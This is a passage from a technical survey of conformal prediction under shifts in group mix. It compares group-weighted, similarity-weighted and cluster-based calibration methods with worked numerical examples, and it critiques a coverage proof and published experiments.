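| 40% | 50% | 83.0% | 72.0% |

The formula uses the classifier's accuracy in the test population. In the running example, a classifier that always answers A is right for 90% of the calibration cases. In a population of only B it is never right, and its threshold of 0.9 covers 45% of the cases.

If accuracy is known to be at least 95% in every group, computing the group thresholds at a 5% error rate restores the 90% guarantee, because 95% − 5% = 90%. This cannot work when accuracy is below 90%. A more flexible repair lets the classifier name several groups:

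1. Choose a part β of the error rate, such as 2% out of 10%.
2. For each group, use its calibration cases to find how low the classifier's probability for that group can go before fewer than 1 − β of its members qualify. This is ordinary conformal prediction with the group as the answer.
3. For a test input, list every group that qualifies, and apply the largest of their thresholds, computed at error rate α − β.

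For a test case from group k, the list omits group k with probability at most β, and the case's score exceeds the group's threshold with probability at most α − β. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α in every group and every mix, however poor the classifier is. In the running example, the thresholds at an 8% error rate are 0.92 and 1.84. If the inputs nearly always reveal the group, the average width in a 50/50 population is 2.76. If the inputs reveal little about the group, nearly every list contains both groups and the width is 3.68, slightly wider than the 3.6 from using the largest threshold alone.

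### Weighting the groups separately for each input

Algorithm 1 of Wang and colleagues uses the classifier's probabilities themselves instead of only the likeliest group.

1. Train a group classifier on cases with known groups.
2. For a test input x, take the classifier's probabilities c₁(x), …, c_K(x).
3. Put them in Algorithm 2's formula in place of the estimated mix, and find the smallest q for which c₁(x)m₁(q)/(n₁+1) + … + c_K(x)m_K(q)/(n_K+1) is at least 1 − α, where m_k(q) again counts group k's calibration scores up to q.
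4. Use this q as the threshold for x, and repeat the last three steps for the next test input.

Algorithm 1 thus treats each input as a population with its own mix of groups. In the running example, an input with a 50% probability of belonging to B gets a threshold of 1.6, the same as for a 50/50 mix, and an input with a 20% probability gets 1.0.

Suppose that in the running example, three quarters of group A's inputs look like A and a quarter look like B, and the reverse holds for group B. In a 50/50 population, an input that looks like A has a 25% probability of belonging to B, so its threshold is 1.2. An input that looks like B has a 75% probability of belonging to B, so its threshold is 1.73. If the scores within each group are unrelated to how the input looks, coverage is exactly 90%. The average width is 2.93, compared with 3.2 for a common threshold.

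Small groups also cause fewer infinite prediction sets under Algorithm 1 than under the largest-threshold rule, which makes every set infinite if any group has too few calibration cases. If one group has only five calibration cases and the others have many, Algorithm 1 at the 90% level gives an infinite threshold only to inputs with more than a 60% probability of belonging to the small group.

Wang and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − α under either of two assumptions about the classifier. The stronger one is that the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that c_k(x) is the true probability that a test case with input x belongs to group k. The weaker one is multicalibration. In every population of a stated family, it requires

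share of group k among cases with output v = v_k

for every group k and every output v = (v₁, …, v_K) that the classifier produces. Among all cases to which the classifier gives B a probability of 0.3, three in ten must belong to B. A multicalibrated classifier can ignore useful information in the input, as long as its outputs are right on average for the cases that receive them.

### A gap in the proof

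The proof fixes the classifier's output at some value v and then reasons as follows.

1. Every test case with output v gets the same threshold, q(v).
2. By assumption, a share v_k of these cases comes from group k.
3. A test case from group k is exchangeable with the calibration cases of group k, so in large samples it scores at or below q(v) with probability F_k(q(v)).
4. Adding up over the groups gives v₁F₁(q(v)) + … + v_K F_K(q(v)), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of q(v).

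Step 3 does not follow from the assumptions. A test case from group k is exchangeable with the group's calibration cases as long as nothing else is known about it. After step 1, its classifier output is also known, so the right comparison is with calibration cases from group k that have the same output. Their scores may be distributed differently from those of the whole group. Step 3 holds if, within each group, the score is independent of the classifier's output.

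This is often doubtful. For example, a blurred photograph makes both the group and the answer hard to determine, so cases whose group is uncertain tend to have high scores.

A small example shows that coverage can fail even with a perfect classifier and unlimited calibration data. Two groups each make up half the population, and α = 0.1. In each group, 90% of inputs are clear, meaning they occur only in that group. The other 10% are ambiguous and equally common in both groups. The scores are as follows.

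| | Clear, score 1 | Clear, score 2 | Clear, score 4 | Ambiguous, score 1 | Ambiguous, score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 85.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 81% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The classifier gives the right group a probability of 1 on clear inputs and each group 0.5 on ambiguous ones. It is Bayes-optimal and multicalibrated in this population. For clear inputs from group 1, the threshold is 1, because 90.5% of the group scores 1. For clear inputs from group 2, it is 3, because 86% of the group scores at most 2 and 91% at most 3. For ambiguous inputs, it is 2, because 95% of group 1 and 86% of group 2 score at most 2, an average of 90.5%.

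| Inputs | Share of population | Threshold | Coverage according to the proof | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, group 1 | 45% | 1 | 90.5% | 95% |
| Clear, group 2 | 45% | 3 | 91% | 90% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 2 | 90.5% | 50% |

Overall coverage is 88.25%. A common threshold of 2 would cover 95% of group 1 and 86% of group 2, or 90.5% of the population. A common threshold doesn't depend on the classifier's output for the individual case, so step 3 isn't needed. Algorithm 2 therefore avoids this problem, although its estimate of the mix can still be wrong.

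The shortfall here is under two percentage points, but it can be larger with the same three thresholds. In one example, group 1 has 80% clear cases with score 1, 10% clear cases with score 2 and 10% ambiguous cases with score 1. Group 2 has 80% clear cases with score 2, 10% clear cases with score 4 and 10% ambiguous cases with score 3. Coverage is then 90% for group 1 and 80% for group 2, an average of 85%. A common threshold of 2 gives average coverage of exactly 90%.

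Labelled calibration cases can reveal the problem. If coverage on held-out cases from a group differs clearly between high and low classifier outputs by more than the change in threshold explains, the score and the output are related. One more round of calibration can also restore a guarantee. Split the calibration set in two, and use the first half to estimate F̂_k, the share of group k's scores at or below a given value. Then give each candidate answer the new score

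u(x, y) = c₁(x)F̂₁(s(x, y)) + … + c_K(x)F̂_K(s(x, y))

Algorithm 1 in effect cuts u off at 1 − α. Choosing the cut-off from the second half instead makes u an ordinary conformal score, so no assumption about the classifier is needed. Weighting the groups then gives coverage for a known mix, and using the largest of the groups' thresholds gives coverage for every mix. In the first example, weighting for the 50/50 mix raises the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 and coverage to 90.5%.

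### Probabilities that are right for the old mix

Algorithm 1 shares a second difficulty with Algorithm 2: when groups overlap, the correct probabilities depend on the mix.

In the running example with two kinds of input, the calibration population is 90% A and 10% B. A classifier that is Bayes-optimal for this population gives an input that looks like A a 3.6% probability of belonging to B, and an input that looks like B a 25% probability of belonging to B. The next table shows what happens when the test population is half A and half B.

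| Method | Threshold if input looks like A | Threshold if input looks like B | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Overall coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old common threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | 94.7% | 47.4% | 71.1% | 1.89 |
| Algorithm 1, probabilities for the old mix | 0.92 | 1.20 | 93.7% | 56.5% | 75.1% | 2.12 |
| Likeliest group in the new mix | 0.90 | 1.80 | 92.5% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 2.70 |
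| Algorithm 1, probabilities for the new mix | 1.20 | 1.73 | 100% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 2.93 |
| Common threshold for the new mix | 1.60 | 1.60 | 100% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 3.20 |
| Largest group threshold | 1.80 | 1.80 | 100% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 3.60 |

With the old probabilities, Algorithm 1 recovers only four of the 19 points lost to the shift. It does worse here than the naive method, even though the classifier was perfect on the distribution it was trained on.

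The adjustment from the maximum likelihood method fixes this by multiplying each group probability by λ_k/π_k and rescaling. For an input that looks like B, it raises the probability of B from 0.25 to the correct 0.75. However, it requires an estimate of the new mix λ, such as the corrected batch estimate or the maximum likelihood estimate. When groups overlap, Algorithm 1 therefore needs the same information about the new mix as a common threshold does, even though it appears to need only one test input at a time.

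An imperfect classifier can be multiaccurate in at most one mix of two groups, so multicalibration, which is a stricter requirement, does not remove the difficulty.

### The ImageNet experiment

Both difficulties disappear when the group can be determined from the input. The classifier's output is then practically constant within each group, so the score cannot depend on it within a group, and the correct group probabilities are close to 0 or 1 in every mix. The main test of Algorithms 1 and 2 is close to this case.

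Wang and colleagues sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection labeled by what each picture shows, into 26 groups of three classes each. They drew 100 test environments with different mixes of the groups. The group classifier had three trainable layers on top of a fixed, pretrained image model. After training the classifier, they applied temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence. They used an oracle method, which is given the true mix, as the ideal for comparison. The table gives approximate results for one image model and a 95% target.

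| Method | Average coverage | Variation across the 100 mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 95% | High, with severe under-coverage in some mixes |
| Largest group threshold | 99% | Low |
| Algorithm 1 | 95% | Low |
| Algorithm 2 | 95% | Low |
| Oracle with the true mix | 95% | Lowest |

Average coverage is a poor test of ordinary conformal prediction. Coverage is a weighted sum of the group coverages, so when random mixes average out to the calibration mix, mean coverage equals the target even if coverage on individual mixes is far from it. The variation in coverage across mixes is more informative, and by that measure both algorithms came close to the oracle.

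Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift. Stronger shifts widened the gap between their algorithms and ordinary conformal prediction, because uneven mixes bring overall coverage closer to the coverage of a few groups. Under mild shifts, the algorithms' coverage was slightly too high, because they add an infinite score to every group's list, whereas ordinary calibration adds only one to the whole pool. The results held for three image models and three ways of computing the score.

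The experiment's design favours the classifier because the groups are disjoint sets of classes. Each photograph has exactly one possible group, and any model that can recognise its class can also identify its group. The experiment therefore contains few of the ambiguous inputs that cause Algorithm 1 to fail.

Because the true class determines the group here, a user can more simply test each candidate class against the threshold of the group that contains it, as in calibration by known class. This guarantees coverage in every group and under every mix of groups without a group classifier. Algorithm 1 would be more useful for groups such as hospitals or camera locations, where the same class occurs in several groups, but inputs are also more likely to be ambiguous in those settings.

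### Coverage weighted by membership

Another approach builds the membership probabilities into the calibration step. It needs neither the independence condition nor the new mix.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a restatement of coverage at every input. Let "covered" be 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 if not. Coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input is equivalent to

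average of f(X) × (covered − (1 − α)) = 0

for every function f of the input. No useful method can achieve this for all functions, but a method can achieve it for a limited family. If the family contains only constants, the equation is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage within that group, and groups may overlap. If f is any function without negative values, the equation means that coverage is 1 − α after a covariate shift that makes each input more or less common in proportion to f.

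The method replaces the single threshold by a function. For a family built from f₁, …, f_d, the threshold is

q(x) = b₁f₁(x) + … + b_d f_d(x)

Quantile regression finds the coefficients by minimising the average pinball loss. The loss is 1 − α per unit of distance for a score above its threshold and α per unit for a score below. Raising b_k slightly raises the thresholds in proportion to f_k, which increases the loss for covered cases and reduces it for missed ones. The two effects balance when the average of f_k × (covered − (1 − α)) is zero, which is the desired equation for f_k. Because the equation holds for each f_k, it also holds for every combination of the functions.

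Fitting the function once to the calibration set makes it slightly too optimistic. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, this led to severe under-coverage even at sample sizes that many users would consider large. They instead refit the function for each test case, with the candidate answer's score included. Coverage in a group is then at least 1 − α, and it exceeds this by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share)

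For two groups, 999 calibration cases and a share of 10%, the excess coverage is at most two percentage points. A randomised version achieves the target coverage exactly.

The guarantee applies to groups that the input determines. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends it to groups that nobody observes at test time. Its functions are the probabilities g_k(x, y) that a calibration case with input x and answer y belongs to group k. Because these probabilities depend on the answer as well as the input, the procedure computes them, and hence a threshold, for each candidate answer at prediction time.

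This covers every mix for a simple reason. When the mix changes from π to λ, a case with input x and answer y becomes more common by the factor

w(x, y) = (λ₁/π₁)g₁(x, y) + … + (λ_K/π_K)g_K(x, y)

This is a weighted sum of the membership probabilities, so it belongs to the family for every λ. One fitted threshold function therefore has coverage of about 1 − α in all the mixes. The probabilities need to be correct only for the calibration population, which has labelled cases for estimating them.

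For the version that refits for each test case, Bairaktari and colleagues bound the error in average coverage by the number of functions times the largest weight w, divided by n + 1. With two groups, 999 calibration cases and a shift from 90/10 to 50/50, the largest weight is 5 and the error is at most one percentage point. Their main version fits the function only once, which is much faster, but its error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(K/n). No method can improve on that rate in general. Both results require the scores to be continuously distributed among cases with the same membership probabilities. Adding a little random noise to the scores can ensure this.

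### Why the answer has to be included

An ordinary group classifier, which sees only the input, can supply the functions if the score carries no further information about the group once the input is known. This condition holds when the groups share the same relation between input and answer, but usually not when they differ in how hard their cases are.

In the running example with two kinds of input, quantile regression on the classifier's probabilities sets one threshold for inputs that look like A and another for inputs that look like B. Both are 90% quantiles in the calibration mix, so they are 0.92 and 1.20, the same as for Algorithm 1 with the old probabilities, and coverage in a 50/50 population is again 75.1%. Wang and colleagues report that the method of Gibbs and colleagues, included for comparison in the ImageNet experiment, averaged about 94% coverage against a 95% target and fell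 below the target in certain mixes.

Including the answer fixes the coverage, but the prediction sets can be strange. Suppose that A and B have identical inputs in the running example. Candidates that score above 1 can only come from B, while those with a lower score have a 5.3% probability of belonging to B. The fitted function therefore sets a threshold of 0.9 for candidates that score up to 1, and 1.9 for candidates that score above 1. The prediction set then leaves out candidates that score between 0.9 and 1 but includes those that score between 1 and 1.9.

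The set then contains all answers with a score up to 0.9 or between 1 and 1.9. It covers exactly 90% of A and 90% of B, so it is valid for every mix. Its total length is 3.6. The plain interval from the largest group threshold has the same length and covers 90% of B and all of A. When the inputs carry no information about the group, membership weighting removes the excess coverage of A without making the sets smaller.

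Bairaktari and colleagues tested the one-time fit on two real problems, estimating the membership probabilities with a classifier that takes the answer as an input. In the first, they predicted personal income from US census data for up to 31 states, with the state withheld at test time. They used 10,000 people per state for training, 4,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Averaged across states, their method's coverage deviated less from the target than that of ordinary conformal prediction or the largest group threshold. The deviation stayed stable as they added states.

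They also tried a simpler classifier that sees only the income model's output and the true income. In theory, these inputs are enough when the score depends on nothing else, and the simpler classifier is easier to learn from limited data. Its coverage was slightly more accurate than that of the classifier with all the inputs, but its prediction sets grew with the number of states, while those of the classifier with all the inputs stayed moderate in size.

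The second task was detecting toxic online comments. The 16 groups combined eight demographic attributes mentioned in the comments with the two possible answers, and a comment could belong to several groups. Membership weighting came closest to the target coverage once the calibration set held more than about 500 cases per group on average. With 250 per group, using a separate threshold for each answer came closer, because it requires estimating only two numbers. That method stopped improving with more data because it ignores the demographic groups.

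### When the membership probabilities are wrong

In these experiments, the classifier learned from cases with both group labels and answers. Often no dataset contains both. A hospital may have X-rays with diagnoses but no record of race, while another source has X-rays with race but no diagnoses. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, for models that predict probabilities. For each group, they use the second source to train a proxy that gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether an input belongs to the group. Besides these predictions, they need to know only the proxy's error rate, the share of all cases it gets wrong.

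Their basic result bounds a model's error on the true group by its error on the proxy group plus a term for the proxy:

true error ≤ proxy-group error + min(e, √(MSE × e))

Here e is the proxy's error rate, and MSE is the model's mean squared error. Each group error is the average bias within the group times the group's share of the population.

The result carries over to coverage if we treat 1 − α as a prediction of whether the set will contain the true answer. With 90% coverage overall, the mean squared error of this prediction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If coverage is also exactly 90% in the proxy group, then for any e below 9%,

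|coverage in the true group − 90%| ≤ e / (the group's share)

A proxy with a 2% error rate therefore allows coverage to deviate by up to four points for a group that makes up half the population, and by up to 20 points for one that makes up a tenth. Counting the two kinds of error separately gives a tighter bound on under-coverage. Each true member that the proxy misses adds at most 0.9 to the shortfall, and each outsider that it wrongly includes adds at most 0.1. If the two errors are equally common, the largest possible shortfall for the smaller group is ten points instead of 20.

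These are worst cases, in which the prediction sets miss exactly the overlooked members. They may still be plausible, because members who look unlike the rest of their group can be hard for both models.

Bharti and colleagues report error rates for proxies on three datasets. For chest X-rays, proxies that used only the image were wrong about whether the patient was a woman in 2.7% of cases, white in 9.2%, and a Black woman in 2.0%. For income prediction from Californian census data without race, the error rate was 12.2% for white women and 2.7% for Black women. On a related task about health insurance, where the data left out sex, the rates were lower, at 4.6% and 0.5%, partly because the data recorded whether a person had recently given birth.

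The low error rates for small groups are less impressive than they look, because an error rate limits the loss of coverage only when it is small relative to the group's share. A useless proxy that never assigns anyone to a group has an error rate equal to the group's share, which is only 2% for a group with a 2% share.

The guarantees for the prediction models need the same caution. When Bharti and colleagues adjusted a decision tree for chest X-rays to be multicalibrated on the proxy groups, the bound on its calibration error in the true groups fell from about 0.42 to 0.13. For income it fell from 0.21 to 0.13, and for health insurance from 0.25 to 0.09. Each group's error is multiplied by its share of the population, so a bound of 0.13 does not limit the error within a group whose share is below 13%. Two other X-ray models already had errors of about 0.03 on the proxy groups, but their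 bounds were still 0.11 and 0.12. Most of what remains in the bounds comes from the proxies' mistakes, which adjusting the prediction model cannot reduce.

A change in the mix adds another source of error, because the proxy's error rate was measured in the old population. If a proxy misses 20% of B's members and wrongly assigns 1% of A's members to B, its overall error rate is 2.9% in a 90/10 population but 10.5% in a 50/50 one. The error rates within each group, 20% and 1%, stay fixed under subpopulation shift, so a user needs those instead of the overall rate.

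Inferring a sensitive attribute also carries risks beyond its effect on coverage. Bharti and colleagues warn that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and recommend using them only to assess and promote fairness. Using a classifier to choose each person's threshold makes the inferred attribute part of the prediction, which may conflict with the laws that kept the attribute out of the data.

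## When no group labels exist anywhere

Sometimes no case has a recorded group, either in the calibration set or at test time. The αδ rule still works if every group has a known minimum share, but its prediction sets are wide. Other methods find structure in the inputs or scores and adapt the threshold to it. When the mix changes, they help only as far as that structure matches the hidden groups.

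### Weighting calibration cases by similarity

Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 3 assumes that similar inputs tend to come from the same group. It compares inputs by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them.

1. Compute the similarity between the test input's embedding and that of every calibration input.
2. Keep the share β of calibration cases with the highest similarity, and discard the rest.
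3. Give each kept case a weight proportional to e^(similarity/σ). Add the test case itself, with a score of infinity and a weight based on its similarity to itself. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. This way of computing weights is called a softmax.
4. Take the weighted quantile of the scores at level 1 − α as the threshold, as in weighted conformal prediction but with similarities in place of likelihood ratios.

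Wang and colleagues introduced the kept fraction β because, in parts of their data, high similarity did not indicate a shared group. Discarding distant cases prevents them from dominating the threshold just because there are many of them. In the ImageNet experiment, the calibration set had about 1,950 images, 75 from each group. Keeping a tenth leaves 195 images, so at least 120 come from groups other than the test image's. The method therefore also relies on those neighbours having similar scores.

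The temperature σ controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. If σ is very large, all kept cases count equally, and with β = 1 the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction. If σ is very small, the test case outweighs all others, because nothing is more similar to it than itself. Suppose 100 kept cases each have a similarity of 0.8 to the test case, which has a similarity of 1 to itself. With σ = 0.7, the test case's infinite score gets 1.3% of the weight. With σ = 0.1, it gets 6.9%, which is more than the 5% a 95% target allows, so the prediction set contains every possible answer.

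No theorem guarantees coverage for Algorithm 3, even when the population has not changed. The proof for weighted conformal prediction requires each case's weight to equal its likelihood ratio and to stay the same whichever case is the test case. Algorithm 3 uses similarities as weights. Swapping the test case with a calibration case changes all of these weights, and they do not estimate how much more common a case has become.

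### Results on images and false answers

Wang and colleagues tested Algorithm 3 on ImageNet with the same 26 groups and 100 random mixes they used for their other algorithms, but withheld the group labels. With β = 0.1, σ = 0.7 and a 95% coverage target, Algorithm 3 reached the target in most mixes. Its coverage varied less between mixes than that of ordinary conformal prediction, but more than that of Algorithms 1 and 2, which use group labels in calibration.

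They also used the method to detect false answers from LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model released in 2024. The questions came from two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics). GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether each answer was correct. They aimed for a chosen recall, the share of false answers that the procedure flags.

The calibration pool had 819 questions of each kind, and the procedure used only those the model had answered wrongly. For each new question, it weighted these wrong answers by how similar their questions were to the new one, then computed a threshold on the score. Two of the three scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and the third came from the agreement between several answers to the same question.

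The published rule has its direction reversed. It sets the threshold at the r-quantile of the false answers' scores, where r is the target recall, and flags answers above it. This would catch only a fraction 1 − r of the false answers. An implementation should instead flag answers at or below the threshold, using a score that is lower for more doubtful answers.

Across 100 mixes of trivia questions and arithmetic problems, average recall was close to the target both with and without similarity weighting. Weighting reduced the variation between mixes, which matters more than the average because a user faces one particular mix. However, the two kinds of question are so different that their embeddings should be nearly enough to tell them apart. The ImageNet groups are similarly easy to recognise, so neither experiment tests the method on groups with similar inputs.

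### Tuning without labelled test data

In further ImageNet experiments, Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the calibration cases and optimised σ separately for each image model, score and coverage target. The best values varied widely. For one model and score, the best σ was 2.05 at a 95% target, 1.65 at 90% and 0.20 at 50%. For another model with the same score, it was 0.70 at every target.

They describe the choice of σ as a trade-off. A smaller σ makes coverage vary less between mixes but moves the average coverage slightly away from the target, while a larger σ does the opposite. Measuring this trade-off requires true answers from several mixes, and they do not say which data they used to tune σ.

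A user with no labelled test data can tune σ only on held-out calibration cases, which all come from the old mix. With these cases, the user can check average coverage in the old population, but not how coverage varies between mixes, which σ is supposed to control. The published results therefore describe a well-tuned version of Algorithm 3 that such a user may be unable to reproduce.

### Correcting the level of the quantile

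Similarity weighting can fail badly even without a shift. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) gives an example with p input variables. Each case lies either at a central point, where the model's error is always zero, or at one of 2p outer points, where errors vary. The central point is nine times as common as any one outer point. Each outer point's only neighbours are itself and the centre, so 90% of the weight around it falls on errors of zero. For a 90% target, the threshold there is almost zero, and the prediction sets miss nearly every answer at the outer points. Overall coverage is then about the share of cases at the centre, which is 82% for one input variable and 31% for ten.

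Localized conformal prediction, Guan's method, corrects this by changing the level of the weighted quantile.

1. Compute similarity weights around each of the n+1 cases in turn, including the test case.
2. For a trial level, compute the weighted quantile around each case, and count the cases that score at or below their own quantile.
3. Find the lowest level at which this count reaches a share 1 − α of all cases.
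4. Use that level for the test case's threshold.

The count treats all n+1 cases alike. If they are exchangeable, the test case is equally likely to be any of them, so coverage is at least 1 − α. The test score is unknown, so in principle we would have to repeat the calculation for every possible value, but Guan gives a fast algorithm that avoids this.

In the example with ten input variables, the correction raises the level from 90% to 98.6%. Coverage is then 100% at the centre, 85.5% at the outer points and 90% overall. The guarantee is still only marginal, so coverage would be 85.5% if the test population consisted entirely of outer points.

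Neighbourhoods also cannot be too small. For a 90% target, if the test case has a weight of 1 before rescaling, all the weights, including its own, must add up to at least 10. This takes the equivalent of nine neighbours identical to it. Otherwise the infinite score has more than 10% of the weight, and the uncorrected threshold is infinite.

Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber proposed a randomised version that doesn't change the level. It adds random noise to the test input and weights the calibration cases by their distance from the noisy input. This also guarantees marginal coverage, but both versions depend on distances between inputs, which become less informative as the number of input variables grows.

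### Clusters learned from the scores

Zhang and Candès (2026), in *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, treat two inputs as similar if the model's errors on them have similar distributions, however far apart the inputs are. They model the distribution of the score at input x as a mixture of J clusters:

r₁(x)f₁ + … + r_J(x)f_J

Here f_j is the score distribution of cluster j, and r_j(x) is the probability that a case with input x belongs to cluster j. The method learns these probabilities from the calibration scores, without group labels.

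1. Give the test case a candidate answer, and estimate the cluster probabilities of all n+1 cases with an algorithm that treats them alike.
2. Draw m cluster numbers at random according to the test case's probabilities, and let L_j be the number of times that cluster j comes up.
3. Weight each case i by r₁(x_i)^L₁ × … × r_J(x_i)^L_J, which is proportional to the probability that this case would have produced the same draws.
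4. Keep the candidate answer if the cases that score at least as high as it, including the test case, have more than a share α of the total weight.

Suppose there are two clusters and m = 10 draws, of which eight give cluster 1 and two give cluster 2. A calibration case with cluster probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.5 and 0.5, and 4,096 times the weight of one with 0.2 and 0.8. A larger m makes the weighting more selective, which brings coverage closer to the target for each kind of input but leaves fewer calibration cases with substantial weight.

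The guarantee requires the random draws because the exact cluster probabilities could identify the test case, while the draws could have come from any of the n+1 cases. The weights are the probabilities, by Bayes' rule, that each case produced the draws. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α among test cases with the same draw frequencies, and so also overall. This holds under exchangeability, even if the mixture model is wrong.

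Zhang and Candès show that without the random draws, the miss rate can exceed its target. In one of their simulations, 40% of cases are hard. Easy cases get a weight of 0.8 when the test case is hard, but hard cases get no weight when the test case is easy. With a 90% coverage target, the miss rate without the draws is about 14.8% by their formula, instead of 10%. The method with random draws stayed on target.

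Coverage for a given input is only approximate. If the scores really follow a mixture, a version of the method without random draws satisfies

miss rate ≤ α + 2 × (weighted average difference in cluster probabilities)

The difference for each calibration case is the sum of the absolute gaps between its true cluster probabilities and the test case's. This bound is loose. With two clusters and a 90% target, gaps of 2.5 percentage points in each probability double the permitted miss rate from 10% to 20%.

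A second bound is tighter when the test case almost certainly belongs to one cluster. If 80% of the calibration weight falls on that cluster, the miss rate is at most about 10%/0.8 = 12.5%.

Zhang and Candès choose J and m on the training data, using cross-validation errors, so the user doesn't need labelled test data to tune the method. They add clusters until the fit stops improving noticeably, and choose m so that most intervals stay finite and stable.

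### Experiments with posterior conformal prediction

Zhang and Candès measured coverage in the worst slice of the input space, where a slice is a range of values along some direction, as in the search by Cauchois and colleagues. On data about violent crime in US communities, with 99 input variables and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered about 80% in the worst slice. Posterior conformal prediction raised this to nearly 90% with intervals of similar length. The randomly localized method and the method of Gibbs and colleagues also reached nearly 90%, but with longer intervals.

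Without being given any groups, the method found a useful division of the communities in the crime data. One of its three clusters consisted mainly of low-income communities, where the model's errors were larger. The cluster probabilities barely changed with population size, which had little effect on the errors.

The advantage was smaller on other data. The method of Gibbs and colleagues gave shorter intervals for predicting how often people share news articles, with slightly lower coverage in the worst slice. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage in the worst slice was only slightly below 90% for predicting the temperature at which materials become superconducting, so there was little to correct. Zhang and Candès expect their method to work less well when a model's accuracy varies across many separate regions, because the method then needs many clusters and wider intervals.

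Hidden clusters can matter even when some groups are on record. In the medical expenditure survey, Zhang and Candès set separate thresholds for women and men. Women whose other characteristics were more typical of men had lower coverage than with a pooled threshold. Patients with those characteristics make up a smaller share of women than of all patients, so they have less influence on the women's threshold. Weighting the women's calibration cases by how typical they were brought coverage to about 90% for both these women and the others.

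### Clusters in a summary of the input

*SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) first reduces each input to a short summary, such as the shares of different topics in a document or the main directions of variation in a neural network's internal features. It then fits a threshold as a function of this summary, using the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues. One part of the function can adjust the threshold separately for each cluster. Another part varies smoothly, so that inputs with similar summaries get similar thresholds.

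Suppose we assign each input to the cluster with the largest share in its summary and give each cluster its own adjustment. The randomised prediction sets then contain the true outcome with probability exactly 1 − α within each cluster, if the data are exchangeable and the summary method treats calibration and test inputs alike. This guarantee applies to the estimated clusters, whether or not they match the true ones. Coverage around an individual point in the summary space is only approximate, and the error can be larger where calibration cases are sparse.

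One simulation tested a change in the mix directly. Each case was a blend of three hidden components. No component dominated in the calibration set, but the same one dominated nearly all test cases. All methods received the estimated blend as input. The table shows results for a 90% target with two prediction models.

| Method | Linear model: coverage | Linear model: set size | Neural network: coverage | Neural network: set size |
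|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedCP | 89.5% | 2.07 | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Gibbs and colleagues | 87.7% | 2.78 | 87.6% | 2.13 |
| Posterior conformal prediction | 92.4% | 2.54 | 91.2% | 0.91 |
| Randomly localized conformal prediction | 90.8% | 2.23 | 91.1% | 0.86 |

SpeedCP came closest to the target coverage and had the smallest sets. With the linear model, however, the standard deviation of coverage across runs was 6 to 13 points for every method, so small differences in coverage there mean little. SpeedCP took 22 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the method of Gibbs and colleagues. It is faster because it calculates how the fitted function changes with the candidate score instead of refitting the function for every candidate.

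For three collections of molecules, Liu and colleagues reduced a neural network's internal features to three dimensions and divided that space into six to eight regions. SpeedCP covered about 90% in each region, while ordinary conformal prediction covered less in some. The average set sizes were similar, at 0.90 and 1.00 on one collection. On brain scans with 256 features, the randomly localized method gave the same coverage and set size as ordinary conformal prediction because it could not find useful neighbours in so many dimensions.

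### Searching for the worst-covered group

One can search for a group with poor coverage instead of modelling all the scores. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to do this. The network compresses each input into a short representation and uses it to predict the probability that the input belongs to the group. They train it to pick the group with the lowest possible coverage, subject to a minimum group size.

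The method then draws several versions of the group at random from these probabilities and computes a prediction set from each version's calibration cases. Every test case, whether or not it belongs to the group, gets the union of these sets and the ordinary pooled set. If all the sets use the same score, this means applying the largest threshold to every case.

The union contains the ordinary prediction set, so overall coverage is at least 1 − α under exchangeability. Xu and colleagues state the same guarantee for the learned groups, but their proof relies on a theorem by Yanfei Zhou and Matteo Sesia which assumes that the search finds the same group as an ideal search would. This assumption is hard to justify with limited data. Small groups are also hard to find reliably, as in the search by Cauchois and colleagues, because their measured coverage is less accurate.

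They tested the method on simulated diagnoses with six classes. The hard group was women labelled red and men labelled blue, so neither gender nor colour alone identified it. With 2,000 cases and a 90% target, the method of Gibbs and colleagues covered 81.9% of the hard group, with an average of 2.53 classes per set. Using the learned groups raised coverage to 90.4%, with an average of 2.76 classes per set.

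On census data with four income brackets, Xu and colleagues added noise to the incomes of young men and older women. Their method covered 89.8% of this group, compared with 83.9% for Zhou and Sesia's method, which selects among recorded attributes. But the average prediction set contained 3.31 of the four brackets, so it gave little useful information.

In both experiments, the inputs included the attributes that defined the hard group. The group was hidden only in that nobody had specified that combination of attributes in advance.

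Xu and colleagues also extended the worst-slice measure to curved regions. In a simulation with slices containing at least 20% of cases, the lowest coverage was 74.8% for straight slices and 67.4% for curved ones. So a method that does well on straight slices, as posterior conformal prediction did, may still cover a curved region poorly.

### Converting scores to local percentiles

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, also model the scores as a mixture, but use the model to build a new score. Their method learns several score distributions shared by all cases and trains a neural network to estimate how much each contributes at a given input. The network averages over several random draws to make these estimates more stable.

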